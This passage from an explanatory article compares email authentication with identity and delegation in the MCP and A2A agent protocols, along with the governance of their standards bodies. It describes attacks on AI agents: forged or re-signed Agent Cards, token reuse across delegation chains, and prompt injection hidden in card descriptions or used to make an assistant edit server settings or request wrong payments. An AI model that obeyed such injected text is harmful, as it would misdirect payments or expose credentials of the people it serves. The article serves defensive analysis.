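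July's version also binds a client's saved credentials to the authorization server that issued them. If a server's metadata changes to point to a different authorization server, the client must not send the old credentials there. This would stop an attacker who has altered Acme's metadata from collecting the secrets that clients use to identify themselves to Acme's authorization server.

Dynamic Client Registration, an older method, is now deprecated. New software shouldn't adopt it, but clients may still use it with authorization servers that don't support metadata documents. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) ranks it below pre-arranged IDs and metadata documents. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), features must stay deprecated for at least twelve months before removal, so dynamic registration should remain until at least July 2027.

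The same revision says that clients should identify themselves on every request and servers on every result. These names are self-declared, like the name a mail server gives in its SMTP greeting, and treating them as proof of identity would repeat one of email's oldest mistakes.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) attributes the July rules to "hard-won lessons from audience confusion and confused-deputy failures". Audience confusion occurs when a server accepts a token meant for a different server. So MCP's designers, like email's, added some protections only after deployment exposed the need for them. They did so within 20 months, mostly by adopting existing parts of OAuth.

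### How one A2A agent finds another

An A2A client starts with the remote agent's Agent Card. A shortened card for Acme's billing agent might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Acme Billing Agent",
  "provider": {"organization": "Acme"},
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://agents.acme.example/a2a"}
  ],
  "securitySchemes": {"acme-login": (login method)},
  "skills": [{"id": "invoice-status"}],
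  "signatures": [{"protected": (key details),
                  "signature": (signature)}]
}
```

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* offers three ways to find an agent's card. A client can fetch it from a standard address on the agent's domain, here `https://acme.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The client can also search a catalogue of agents, or the client's operator can configure the card in advance. Agents must publish a card, and production systems must use encrypted connections. Clients should verify the server's TLS certificate.

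The card's `securitySchemes` field lists the login methods the agent accepts. Birch's agent gets the right credentials through a separate process, such as an OAuth login, and sends them with every request. The receiving agent must authenticate each request against its declared requirements. This is stricter than MCP's optional authorization, but it adds little protection if the agent declares no requirements.

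A2A also requires access checks on tasks. Acme's agent must confirm that Birch is allowed to see a task before returning it, cancelling it or sending updates about it. When Birch asks for a list of tasks, the agent must return only those that Birch may see. The agent must check permission before any database search that could reveal whether a task exists. A2A lets each agent's operator decide what users may access, so an agent can follow the protocol and still give its users too much access.

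### What a card signature proves

Signing an Agent Card is optional in A2A 1.0. To sign one, Acme removes the signature field and any unset default values. It then puts the remaining text into a standard form, with the fields sorted and unimportant spaces removed, so that two programs holding the same card produce exactly the same text. Acme signs the result with its private key and adds the signature to the card.

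Birch's agent verifies the card by repeating the preparation and checking the signature against Acme's public key. The signature includes an ID for the key and may include a web address for downloading it. The client can instead use a list of keys it already trusts. Clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but they don't have to.

AG2, a toolkit for building agents, leaves both card signing and verification off unless a developer turns them on, according to its *Card Signing* documentation. The two settings are independent, so an operator can sign every card without any client checking the signatures. *Card Signing* also explains that someone who can alter a card could send a client's requests to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the agent doesn't have.

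A valid signature ties the card to a key, but the A2A verification steps don't compare the key's location with the agent's address or with the company named in the card, so A2A has no equivalent of DMARC alignment. An attacker could copy Acme's card, change the agent's address, sign the new version with their own key and include a link to that key. The signature would be valid even though Acme had nothing to do with it.

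The client's operator must still decide whether to trust the signer and give work to the organisation behind the key. This is easy to miss because the Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as providing "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare (2026) is more careful in *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide on the foundation's own site: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity".

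How much a signature adds depends on where the client found the card. If Birch's agent downloads the card from acme.example over a properly checked TLS connection, the agent already knows which domain supplied it. The signature still helps if an attacker has changed the file on Acme's web server without getting the signing key. If the card comes from a public catalogue, TLS proves only that the catalogue supplied it. The signature is then the main evidence that the card came from Acme, provided Birch knows Acme's key.

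Cards can also contain prompt injection. Ghumare warns that a card's descriptions and example requests may enter the client's language model, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. A valid signature would cover those instructions too.

### Four billing agents

Suppose Birch's purchasing agent needs Acme's bank details. It could meet four billing agents that correspond to the four invoices in the email example.

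| Agent | TLS certificate | Card signature | Birch's login | What the checks prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine agent at agents.acme.example | Valid for Acme's domain | Valid with Acme's key | Acme recognises Birch | Birch has reached Acme's domain, and a holder of Acme's key signed the card |
| Forged copy of Acme's card, with the attacker's server address | Valid for the attacker's domain | Invalid if the attacker leaves Acme's signature in place | The attacker may receive Birch's credentials | Somebody changed the card after Acme signed it |
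| Attacker's agent at acme-billing.example | Valid for the attacker's domain | Valid with the attacker's key | Works as the attacker intends | The attacker controls acme-billing.example and signed its card |
| Acme's agent after a compromise | Valid for Acme's domain | Valid with Acme's key | Acme recognises Birch | The same as for the genuine agent |

An attacker who alters Acme's card can remove Acme's signature, which works against clients that accept unsigned cards, or sign the altered card with their own key, which works against clients that accept any valid signature. To block both attacks, Birch must accept only cards signed with Acme's key.

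A forged card can also expose Birch's login. If the attacker leaves Acme's login method in the card, Birch could get a genuine token from Acme's authorization server and send it to the attacker's address. The attacker might then use the token with the real Acme agent. MCP requires a token to name its intended server, which is meant to prevent this reuse. In A2A, the protection depends on the login method, because the protocol leaves it to other standards to define how credentials are obtained.

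The agent at acme-billing.example passes every technical check. An equivalent MCP server would also pass the issuer check, since the attacker can run their own authorization server and name it truthfully. Birch needs other information to avoid the fraud, such as an approved list of supplier domains or keys. A company with few suppliers can keep such a list, but an agent that searches the open internet for services will often have nothing to compare a new name with.

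In the last case, the damage depends on how the attacker got in. If prompt injection has misled the language model but the surrounding software still works, Acme's access checks may keep one customer's tasks hidden from another, but they can't make the model give the correct bank details. An attacker who controls the whole server can disable the checks as well. In either case, Birch sees a valid certificate and card.

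### Whose authority arrives after two hops

Delegation chains raise the same problem as forwarded email, because the final receiver deals directly only with the last machine in the chain. Suppose Dana asks Birch's assistant to pay Acme's invoice. The assistant gives the task to a bookkeeping agent at another company, which calls a payment tool at Birch's bank. After these two hops, the bank has to work out whose authority the request carries.

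The bookkeeping agent could use its own credentials. The bank would then know which agent called it, but not that Dana had asked for the payment, much as SPF can identify a forwarder but not the author's domain. If the agent can make payments for all its customers, it could also become a confused deputy, because one customer might trick it into spending another's money.

The assistant could instead pass Dana's token along the chain. The bank would see Dana's authority but might not know which agent was using it. The bookkeeping agent could also use the token for anything else it permits. MCP prohibits MCP servers from forwarding tokens this way.

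A2A also lets an agent ask for more permission during a task. The bookkeeping agent can pause the task and send an authorization request back to Birch's assistant, which can pause its own task and ask Dana. A server handling forwarded email has no comparable way to stop and ask the original sender for approval. The new credential should go directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent in the chain can read what it relays. If the credential has to go through the chain, A2A recommends that only the agent that requested it be able to use it, and that any sensitive contents be encrypted for that agent.

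### What AIMS and signed delegation add

Engineers at the IETF are working on a more general answer. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a set of functions for giving agents identities and controlling their access. AIMS uses existing standards wherever possible. The draft's authors work at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, so the details may change.

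In AIMS, every agent has a unique identifier and credentials that prove it controls that identifier. The credentials should expire quickly, so that a thief has little time to use them. Before issuing them, the system can check the agent's software and the machine it runs on. Email authentication doesn't go this far, since a DKIM signature doesn't show the condition of the server that made it. But the check won't detect a malicious instruction that the agent reads later.

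For delegation, the bookkeeping agent would exchange the token it received for a new one that works only at the bank's payment tool. Its contents might include:

```
client_id:  the bookkeeping agent
sub:        Dana
aud:        the bank's payment tool
scope:      make a payment
```

The bank can now see both the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it, and must consider both when deciding whether to allow the payment. The assistant between them may not appear in these fields. Kasselman and colleagues rely on logs to reconstruct the full chain. Each log must record the agent, the user, the requested action, the decision and an identifier that connects related events, and any tampering must be detectable.

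The companies in this chain probably use different authorization servers. The bookkeeping agent would get a signed grant from one authorization server, then exchange it for a token at the bank's. This works only if the bank has agreed to trust the first server. Mail receivers using ARC similarly had to decide which forwarders to trust, but a bank may find it easier to make agreements with a few business partners than a mail provider would with every mailing list.

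AIMS also uses transaction tokens within a single service. When the bank's payment tool receives the request, it can exchange the access token for one that covers only this payment. Somebody who steals the new token from an internal log can't use it for another payment or increase the amount. But if an attacker misled an agent into requesting the wrong amount, the token will still cover that amount.

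Signed delegation would put more of the chain into the message. Dana's login system could sign a statement allowing the assistant to pay Acme up to a set amount. The assistant could then sign a narrower statement for the bookkeeping agent. The bank would verify both and reject any payment that exceeded either limit. This resembles the DKIM2 proposal for email. The bank would still need to know whose keys to accept, and Dana's request would have to contain limits that software can check.

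AIMS addresses prompt injection mainly by limiting what a misled agent can do. Separate software uses the credentials, and the language model must not have access to them, so hostile text can't make the model reveal them. In *Re*, a message to the working group's mailing list, Bu (2026) noted that this software can still enforce its own restrictions when prompt injection has misled the model that plans the task. For example, if Dana's token permits only reading invoices, the model can't use it to make a payment.

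User approval could catch some attacks that these restrictions allow. AIMS requires the authorization server to confirm the permission before the agent proceeds, so a click inside the agent's own interface is not enough. Kasselman and colleagues say that approvals that arise mid-task may need further design work. They also don't cover how the agent turns a request such as "pay what we owe Acme" into specific permissions. If the agent gets that step wrong, every later system may correctly authorise a payment that Dana never wanted.

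## How the standards were made and who controls them

An open working group tried to write email's first authentication standard and failed. Small private groups did most of the early work on the next two standards. Companies wrote the agent protocols MCP and A2A, and the foundation that now hosts both gives most of its votes to eight companies.

### MARID and Microsoft's patents

In 2004 the IETF formed a working group called MARID (MTA Authorization Records in DNS) to standardise how domains list their mail servers, also known as mail transfer agents or MTAs. The group had two main proposals. SPF checked the connecting machine against the domain in the envelope. Microsoft's Sender ID checked it against an address from the message headers, which the receiver picked by working out who had most likely submitted the message.

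Microsoft had applied for patents in the United States, Europe, Japan, China, South Korea and India, according to Sandbo's *Updated Microsoft's Statement about IPR* (2004). The applications were likely to include claims that anyone implementing the two Sender ID drafts together would infringe. Microsoft offered a licence, but the Apache Software Foundation told the working group in *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004) that its spam filter and mail server could not use Sender ID under the licence's terms. The Debian operating system project also refused, according to Virus Bulletin's *IETF rejects sender ID* (2004). Andrew Newton, one of MARID's chairs, found rough consensus that the group should not ignore the patent claims. Members could not see the applications, so they could not tell what the claims covered. AOL, Sender ID's biggest supporter after Microsoft, then withdrew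 its backing, according to *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group*.

The IETF closed the MARID working group on 22 September 2004, a month after the deadline for its main document. Hardie (2004), in *IETF MARID Working Group to Close*, blamed the patents only in part. Participants had disagreed from the start about what the DNS record should contain and how receivers should check it, and they kept reopening questions that earlier compromises should have settled. Bortzmeyer (2012), in *RFC 6686*, is much harsher, accusing Microsoft of intensely obstructing SPF and the IETF of giving in to that obstruction in 2006.

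That year the IETF published both proposals as experiments and asked for two years of observation, but it took six. *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012) reports a survey of a million popular domains in which 39.6% had published an SPF record and fewer than 1% a Sender ID record. In a sample of about 150,000 messages, the two methods gave the same result more than 95% of the time. Hotmail, Microsoft's own mail service, found about 80% agreement across billions of messages. No data showed that either method was substantially more accurate in practice, so MARID had disbanded over a choice that made little measurable difference to receivers.

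Kucherawy found 13 commercial implementations of Sender ID and no free ones, but concluded that a shortage of software had not decided the contest. The patents therefore may not explain why Sender ID failed.

Expert review had drawbacks too. SPF's developers, who started outside the IETF, stored its records in the DNS's general-purpose text type. DNS experts pressed them to adopt a new record type made for SPF. Fewer than 2% of domains ever published one, and almost no receivers queried it. The transition rules were also faulty, since two systems could each comply fully and still fail to work together. Kucherawy says nobody caught this because the text went out without proper IETF review. SPF didn't get its present standard text until 2014, ten years after MARID's deadline.

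### How DomainKeys and a rival became DKIM

Yahoo and Cisco were meanwhile working separately on digital signatures for mail. Yahoo put its scheme, DomainKeys, into experimental use in 2003, according to *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM)* (Kucherawy, 2016). Cisco's was called Identified Internet Mail. Jon Callas, then chief technology officer of the encryption company PGP, recalls in *DKIM history, was IETF relevance (was Memories of Flag Day?)* (2023) that he agreed to help Yahoo and got a call from Cisco about two weeks later. He says both companies wanted to recognise a bank's message after an alumni association had forwarded it, which SPF can't do.

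In August 2004 engineers opened an IETF mailing list to plan a working group on signed mail, and its draft charter cited five proposals. Separately, a private group that included people from Yahoo, Cisco, Sendmail, Microsoft and Verisign combined Yahoo's and Cisco's schemes. Crocker (2023), in *DKIM timeline*, dates the disclosure of this effort to 31 May 2005. Crocker, who took part, described the group at the time as "a pre-chartering design team" but calls it a cabal in the timeline.

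Yahoo and Cisco announced the result the next day. They offered DKIM royalty-free, which avoided the licensing trouble that had hurt Sender ID. Cisco (2005) reported that Yahoo was already receiving more than 350 million messages a day with DomainKeys signatures. The IETF chartered a DKIM working group in January 2006 and published the specification in May 2007, three years after Yahoo announced DomainKeys.

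While the companies were still combining their work privately, Crocker said in *Cisco, Yahoo Work on Authentication Differences* that attempts to merge competing proposals inside the IETF usually go badly, so the IETF had to wait for a merged text.

The drawback is that the history is poorly recorded. Hardie's reasons for ending MARID are still public, but the people who made DKIM disagree about what happened. Crocker regards Cisco's contribution as minor. Thomas, who worked on Cisco's scheme, replies in *IETF relevance (was Memories of Flag Day?)* (2023) that Cisco had submitted its draft first. Thomas also says that the merger took place at a meeting in Thomas's house in San Francisco and that Crocker was not there. Crocker (2023), writing under the same title, answers by describing advising Yahoo long before the IETF was involved. An engineer who wants to know why DKIM lacks some feature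 of Cisco's design has only these memories to rely on.

### The private group behind DMARC

DMARC grew out of a deal between PayPal and Yahoo. Phishers often forged PayPal's name, so PayPal began working with Yahoo in 2006, and by 2007 Yahoo was blocking forged PayPal mail using DomainKeys and SPF (dates from dmarcian's *Brief history of email authentication*, 2015). This worked because PayPal could tell Yahoo directly that all its real mail would pass. Other senders needed a public way to tell mailbox providers the same thing.

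Fifteen organisations announced one on 30 January 2012, after what *DMARC.org to combat deceptive emails* (2012) describes as 18 months of work. The Associated Press (2012) listed them:

- the mailbox providers Microsoft, Yahoo, AOL and Google
- Bank of America, Fidelity Investments and PayPal
- Facebook, LinkedIn and American Greetings
- Agari, Cloudmark, eCert, Return Path and the Trusted Domain Project, which worked on email security

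This group was well suited to stopping forged bank mail, because some members were harmed by the forgeries and others ran email services that could reject them. But the list includes no university, small mail host or organisation devoted to mailing lists.

The group planned to gather experience and then take DMARC to the IETF. By April 2014 the specification was still a draft, on track to be published without going through an IETF working group. Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo had already implemented it.

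### Yahoo's reject policy

Over the weekend of 5 and 6 April 2014, Yahoo told receivers to reject any mail showing a yahoo.com address that failed DMARC. John Levine, who later co-edited the 2026 standard, found out when a subscriber to a church mailing list posted from a Yahoo account and Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself sent back many rejections. Levine described this in a message to the IETF mailing list, *Yahoo breaks every mailing list in the world including the IETF's* (2014).

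People with accounts elsewhere, such as Gmail, also risked being removed from a mailing list because somebody else had posted from Yahoo. Levine suggested suspending posts from all yahoo.com addresses and telling those users to get another account. Simes (2014), in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, describes cleaning up several lists by collecting Yahoo users' addresses from error logs, writing a script to notify them in small batches, and holding their posts for approval.

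Operators argued about whether Yahoo had made a mistake. One contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators, called it an informed choice, since everybody knew that DMARC and mailing lists were incompatible. Another pointed out that early drafts had used the word "transactional", which suggests that DMARC was meant more for receipts and bank statements than for personal mail. Levine (2014), in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, accepted that Yahoo was entitled to change the purpose of its mail service but complained that it had given list operators no warning.

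The division of work looks worse if Yahoo knew what its choice would do. Yahoo reduced forgery of its own domain, while volunteers did the repairs on other systems. AOL adopted a reject policy the same year, and mailing lists began rewriting the From line to get their mail through.

Work on a successor to the 2015 informational DMARC specification began in earnest only after the IETF finished ARC in 2019. The standards-track version came out on 20 May 2026, more than 14 years after DMARC's public launch. It advised against Yahoo's choice, but mailing lists had already been using the workaround for twelve years.

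### The Agentic AI Foundation

Like DomainKeys, MCP began as one company's design. Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation when the Linux Foundation launched that body on 9 December 2025. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. The foundation added agentgateway in June 2026, A2A in August and Agent Router in September.

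The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in tiers. The eight platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter caps that tier at eight, so another company can join it only if a member leaves or the cap changes. The foundation's *Members* page lists a platinum place at $350,000 and marks it "Not Available".

Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and decides on new projects. Gold members share a single seat, so American Express, JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Red Hat all have the same representative, Zhong Wu of Shopify. Silver and associate members have no seat. The technical committee has one representative from each platinum company and none from the lower tiers, with a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

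The strongest power is a temporary veto. During a three-year startup period, a platinum member that has contributed a project can block changes to the charter, new policies, new projects and any increase in the platinum cap. Bucknall and colleagues, who examined the charter, say Anthropic, Block and OpenAI hold this veto. They found no similar period and no platinum cap at the two other Linux Foundation bodies they compared it with, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation.

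The foundation presents itself as open. Nalley (2026), who works for AWS and chairs the foundation's board, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that its job is to keep these technologies from evolving "under the proprietary control of a few companies". Some evidence supports this. Ninety-seven companies joined at the first opportunity, bringing the total to 146 by February 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* reports that more joined later. Anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, and members of every tier can join the seven working groups, on subjects such as identity and security. Nalley also credits the move to neutral governance with helping OpenAI and Anthropic, two direct competitors, jointly design a way to show interactive displays inside chat applications.

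All of this lets outsiders see and contribute to the work, but gives them very little say when a platinum member disagrees. Mailing list operators in 2014 would have needed to influence decisions as well as see the work.

The foundation looks safer than MARID on patents. MCP's rules generally require contributors to license code and specification text under the Apache License 2.0, which includes a licence to any of the contributor's patents that the contribution would infringe. A contributor would therefore find it hard to repeat what Microsoft did with Sender ID, but the licence would not bind an outside company that holds its own patent.

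### MCP's lifetime maintainers

A hierarchy of engineers, not the foundation's board, writes MCP. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, head the hierarchy. Under the Model Context Protocol project's published governance rules, they can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the core maintainers, six other engineers who steer the specification. According to the project's description of its ranks, the lead maintainer role is "held for life", which makes each holder what open-source programmers call a benevolent dictator for life.

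Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol take part as individuals, and no company owns a seat. The project adopted this rule partly to prevent capture by any single organisation. Yet both lead maintainers work for Anthropic, and Bucknall and colleagues found that the whole leadership came from the eight platinum companies. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is both a core maintainer and a member of the foundation's board. The rule lets maintainers keep their place when they change jobs, and OpenAI could not simply replace Cooper as a maintainer with somebody more obedient. But it can't stop maintainers from sharing their employer's view of what matters.

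The choice of people has some advantages for security, because Delimarsky, who now holds one of the two vetoes over the protocol, is a specialist in logins. Email never had an equivalent. Delimarsky co-authored MCP's authorization specification and introduced the rule that ties each access token to one server, according to the project's April announcement of the promotion (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project also named Clare Liguori of AWS a core maintainer in that announcement.

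This arrangement is difficult to change because only the two lead maintainers can propose an amendment, which then needs the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. Bucknall and colleagues slightly overstate the lead maintainers' power when they write that only two people can make any decision to increase accountability, since those two can't pass an amendment alone.

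### The comparison with the IETF

In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues compared these arrangements with the IETF's. They concluded that when protocols neglect security early on, the resulting gaps become harder to fix as adoption grows. They also found that a few people and companies make the decisions about agent protocols, which raises questions of legitimacy if the protocols become critical infrastructure.

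The paper's evidence for the first conclusion is the slow uptake of secure internet protocols. The IETF published a standard for encrypted web traffic in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. Certificates were expensive and hard to set up. Encryption became widespread after a free certificate service appeared, browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required it on federal websites. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. The paper argues that the conditions for such a deficit are present in MCP, but doesn't show that MCP already has one.

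For the second conclusion, the main difference lies in how people reach the top and how others can remove them.

| Body | Who chooses the leaders | How others can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | A committee of ten active participants, drawn at random, appoints many of them | Twenty eligible participants can petition for a recall committee, which needs a three-quarters vote |
| Agentic AI Foundation board | Each platinum company appoints one member, and gold members share one | The wider community has no way to do so |
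| MCP lead maintainers | Founders hold the role, and succession rules fill a vacancy | The wider community has no way to do so |
| PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models | A lead maintainer holds final authority | A supermajority of core maintainers can vote the lead out |
| Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines | Active contributors elect a seven-member committee | Members face election every two years |

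PyTorch is perhaps the fairest comparison because it also has a dictator for life, though its core maintainers can end the appointment. At MCP, the lead maintainers can remove the core maintainers but cannot be removed by them.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge doubts about how democratic the IETF is. Critics accuse companies of capturing it by paying employees to take part "as individuals". Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of draft documents. Other critics say the IETF's confrontational style keeps non-profit groups out. Its thousands of participants don't represent any particular group among the billions of people who use its protocols.

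The paper also acknowledges that its two conclusions may conflict. If security has to come early, a small group with final authority may deliver it fastest, because its leaders can prioritize a fix and impose it. The paper responds that people may reject even good decisions if they consider the process illegitimate. I would give more weight to a simpler worry it also raises, that the leaders might reject a security measure their employers dislike.

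### Who answers for a weakness in local servers

A dispute in April 2026 made that worry more concrete. MCP servers often run on the user's computer. To start one, the AI application passes a command from its settings to the operating system. The security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits did this without checking the command, so anyone able to change the settings could run any program. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* gives OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations.

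OX had repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the shared software, and said that doing so would have protected millions of users at once. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. It argued that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) assumes trustworthy settings, so each application's developer has to protect them. The MCP project's security policy is similar for local servers that have been launched. A malicious one can already run code because somebody chose to run it, and anyone who wants to confine it must set that up themselves.

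Anthropic's position is reasonable for a developer who types the command themselves. It is weaker for products that let strangers reach the settings through a web page, or where prompt injection can make an AI assistant edit them. OX reported cases of both. The developers of those products made mistakes, but they were building on the same official software.

One proposed remedy was to have applications launch only servers with a verified description file. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server authors would have had to publish the files, and application makers would have had to enforce them. Anthropic avoided that breakage but left others to deal with the weakness. As with the breakage from Yahoo's 2014 change, the work fell on people who had no vote. The dispute also shows that central control allows quick fixes only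 when the small group in charge agrees that there is something to fix.

### NIST and the competing identity proposals

Governments have so far mostly worked alongside the companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote trusted adoption of agents and cement US "dominance at the technological frontier". Bucknall and colleagues list two early products: a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and a request for comments on agent security. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have also begun work on agent standards.

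Several groups are therefore working on agent identity at once. The IETF has the AIMS draft, NIST has a concept paper, MCP has client metadata files, and A2A has signed cards. The foundation's identity and trust working group is considering how agents should establish trust for transactions while keeping a human involved.

Like MARID, this field has many proposals, but they compete less directly than SPF and Sender ID, which addressed the same problem. A metadata file identifies the program asking for a login, a signed card protects an agent's description of itself, and AIMS covers credentials and delegation, so a company could adopt all three. The more likely problem is incompatibility between systems, since a bank might accept one kind of agent identity while its customer's software supplies another.

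A slow official process might also produce standards too late to matter. In the 1980s the European Community and large manufacturers backed a family of network standards called OSI, which national delegations negotiated in committee before working versions existed. Universities were already using TCP/IP, the protocols that now run the internet. By the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their own work by email over TCP/IP. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that policymakers should engage with protocols from industry, as NIST is doing, instead of waiting for formal bodies to produce their own.

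### Small steering groups and open ones

Email's history suggests that small groups write standards faster than open ones. The open MARID group produced no standard, while one private team merged two signature schemes in about a year and another wrote DMARC in 18 months. MCP's maintainers added most of its login protections within 20 months of launch. Small groups can also keep a design coherent while it changes quickly, which is MCP's stated reason for limiting the number of core maintainers.

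Comparing DKIM with MARID slightly overstates the advantage of private teams. DKIM's private team handed its work to an open working group, which spent more than a year on it before publication. MARID also faced a patent dispute that no meeting format could have removed.

Open groups are better at finding out whom a standard will hurt. The IETF works through mailing lists, so a strict DMARC policy would have affected its own participants. They had less chance to object while a private group controlled the text, and by the time they did, the largest mailbox providers had deployed it. For agent protocols, the people in the position of mailing list operators are probably small server developers and companies that use agents but don't sell them. Silver membership gives such a company a place in a working group but no vote on the board.

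Some remedies would cause little delay. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation has a separate technical board for organisations that use but don't sell its software. A removal vote like PyTorch's would not delay an ordinary security fix, because it matters only when the other maintainers have lost confidence in the lead. At MCP, either Soria Parra or Delimarsky would have to propose it.

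## Scans and tests of mail domains and agent servers

DNS records are public, so researchers can see which domains have SPF and DMARC records. They can also connect to a public MCP server and see whether it requires a login. These scans test the prediction that organisations adopt optional authentication late and set it up weakly. Researchers have found weak setups in both email and MCP, but MCP servers have added logins much sooner than domains added DMARC.

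### DMARC on popular domains

Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, in *From Matrix to Metrics*, looked up the DMARC records of 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. On the first day, 55.6% of the domains had a record and 55.0% had a valid one. The researchers sorted the valid records by what a receiver following them would do with forged mail.

| Treatment of forged mail | Domains | Share of valid records |
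|---|---|---|
| No action, for the main domain or its subdomains | 28,133 | 51.2% |
| Quarantine or reject for only some messages | 983 | 1.8% |
| At least quarantine for all messages | 11,163 | 20.3% |
| Reject for all messages | 14,682 | 26.7% |

More than half of the valid records therefore still allowed some forged mail through. A policy of "none" doesn't block forged mail, and an owner can exempt subdomains from a strict policy through a separate DMARC setting. If Acme chooses "reject" for acme.example but "none" for its subdomains, a forger can send invoices from an invented name such as accounts.acme.example. "Reject" was the main policy at 16.1% of all domains, but only 14.7% applied it to every message and every subdomain.

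Länge and colleagues recommend rejecting all failing mail and collecting reports about it. The share of domains that do both rose from 13.1% to 14.8% over the eight months, while the share with any DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. If that pace continued, half of the domains would have the recommended setup in about 2039. Adoption has sometimes grown faster. In earlier measurements they cite, which covered other sets of domains, it was below 5% before 2019. Part of the later growth came after large mail providers began to require DMARC.

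On the first day, only 625 records were invalid, about 1.1% of the total. The most common fault was a bad reporting address, often one without the required "mailto:" at the start. Eleven records had a policy that does not exist, such as "quarantinei" or "reject/quarantine". Most owners had published a valid record, but far fewer had moved to a policy that blocks forgeries.

A newer scan found more enforcement. Palisade, a company that works on email authentication, checked 99,300 popular domains on 14 August 2026. Chenard, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, reports that 58.1% published DMARC and that 64.0% of those had a policy of quarantine or reject. The share of all domains that enforced DMARC was therefore:

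```
0.581 x 0.640 = 0.372
```

That is about 37%, or roughly 36,900 domains. The nearest equivalent in the April 2025 scan is 26%, but the difference may not all be due to growth in enforcement. The scans may have covered different domains, and Chenard's count may include records that Länge and colleagues would have classed as giving no protection.

Palisade also grouped domains by the service that receives their mail. After an adjustment for popularity, 89.4% of Microsoft 365 domains and 80.6% of Google Workspace domains published DMARC. So domains without DMARC must be concentrated outside these two services, and some of them may not use email at all. Domains that don't use email still need a policy, because a forger can put them in the From line as easily as domains that do.

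Using a large mail provider does not ensure that a domain enforces DMARC. About a third of the Microsoft 365 domains that published DMARC, and slightly more of the Google Workspace ones, only monitored failures. Of all domains that published DMARC, 20.7% gave no address for summary reports, so their owners lacked the information they would need to enforce a stricter policy. Among domains with SPF records, 2.6% had lookups that failed, which can happen when a record depends on too many outside services.

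### How an old SPF record exposes a whole organisation

A strict DMARC policy can still fail if the parts of the mail system do not work together correctly. Chen, Paxson and Jiang showed in *Composition Kills* (2020) that a mail server and a mail program can parse the same malformed message differently, so that the server authenticates one domain while the reader sees another. In 2023, Liu and colleagues showed that attackers could forward forged messages through a large mail provider, and that some receivers accepted them because they trusted the provider's servers.

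Hamza, Jonker and colleagues (2026), in *Split Alignment*, measured a simpler weakness on a much larger scale. They collected 34.6 million subdomains under 3.2 million organisational domains, all with DMARC records, and looked for SPF or DKIM records that an attacker could exploit. They found 528,000 exploitable subdomains, nearly all because of SPF.

About 35,000 of the SPF records ended in `+all` or plain `all`, which authorises every machine on the internet. Another 493,000 listed IP addresses that an attacker might be able to rent from a cloud company. Only 11 of the 3.7 million subdomains with DKIM records had a compromised key.

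Suppose Acme once sent mail from a rented cloud server and listed that server in the SPF record for old-project.acme.example. Acme later gave up the server but forgot to remove it from the record. An attacker who rents the same IP address can now exploit relaxed alignment to send mail from billing@acme.example that passes DMARC. A forged invoice sent this way might appear with Acme's BIMI logo.

Hamza and colleagues found 81,000 organisations with at least one vulnerable subdomain. For 79,000 of them, about 2.5% of the organisational domains in the dataset, an attacker could use the subdomain to forge mail from the organisation's main domain and others under it. Most owners had never set an alignment mode, so the relaxed default applied. These figures cover domains that could be exploited, not actual attacks, and an attacker may need several attempts to get the right cloud address.

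Mail companies give their customers little reason to change the default. Of 11 services whose documentation the researchers read, four recommended relaxed alignment and six recommended no particular setting. Strict alignment is a practical problem for many of these companies because they put a special subdomain in the envelope to collect notices of failed delivery.

### Taking SPF out of the DMARC decision

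Hamza and colleagues propose a remedy called Split Alignment that works with existing mail software. Acme would publish records like these:

```
_dmarc.acme.example.
  TXT "v=DMARC1; p=reject; adkim=s; aspf=s"
acme.example.
  TXT "v=spf1 -all"
spf.acme.example.
  TXT "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
2026a._domainkey.acme.example.
  TXT "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=(Acme's public key)"
```

The settings `adkim=s` and `aspf=s` turn on strict alignment. Acme's server puts spf.acme.example in the envelope and signs the message with acme.example's DKIM key. SPF passes, and spam filters can still use that result, but spf.acme.example does not align with acme.example, so only the DKIM signature can produce a DMARC pass. An attacker who exploits a forgotten SPF record can no longer use it to forge acme.example.

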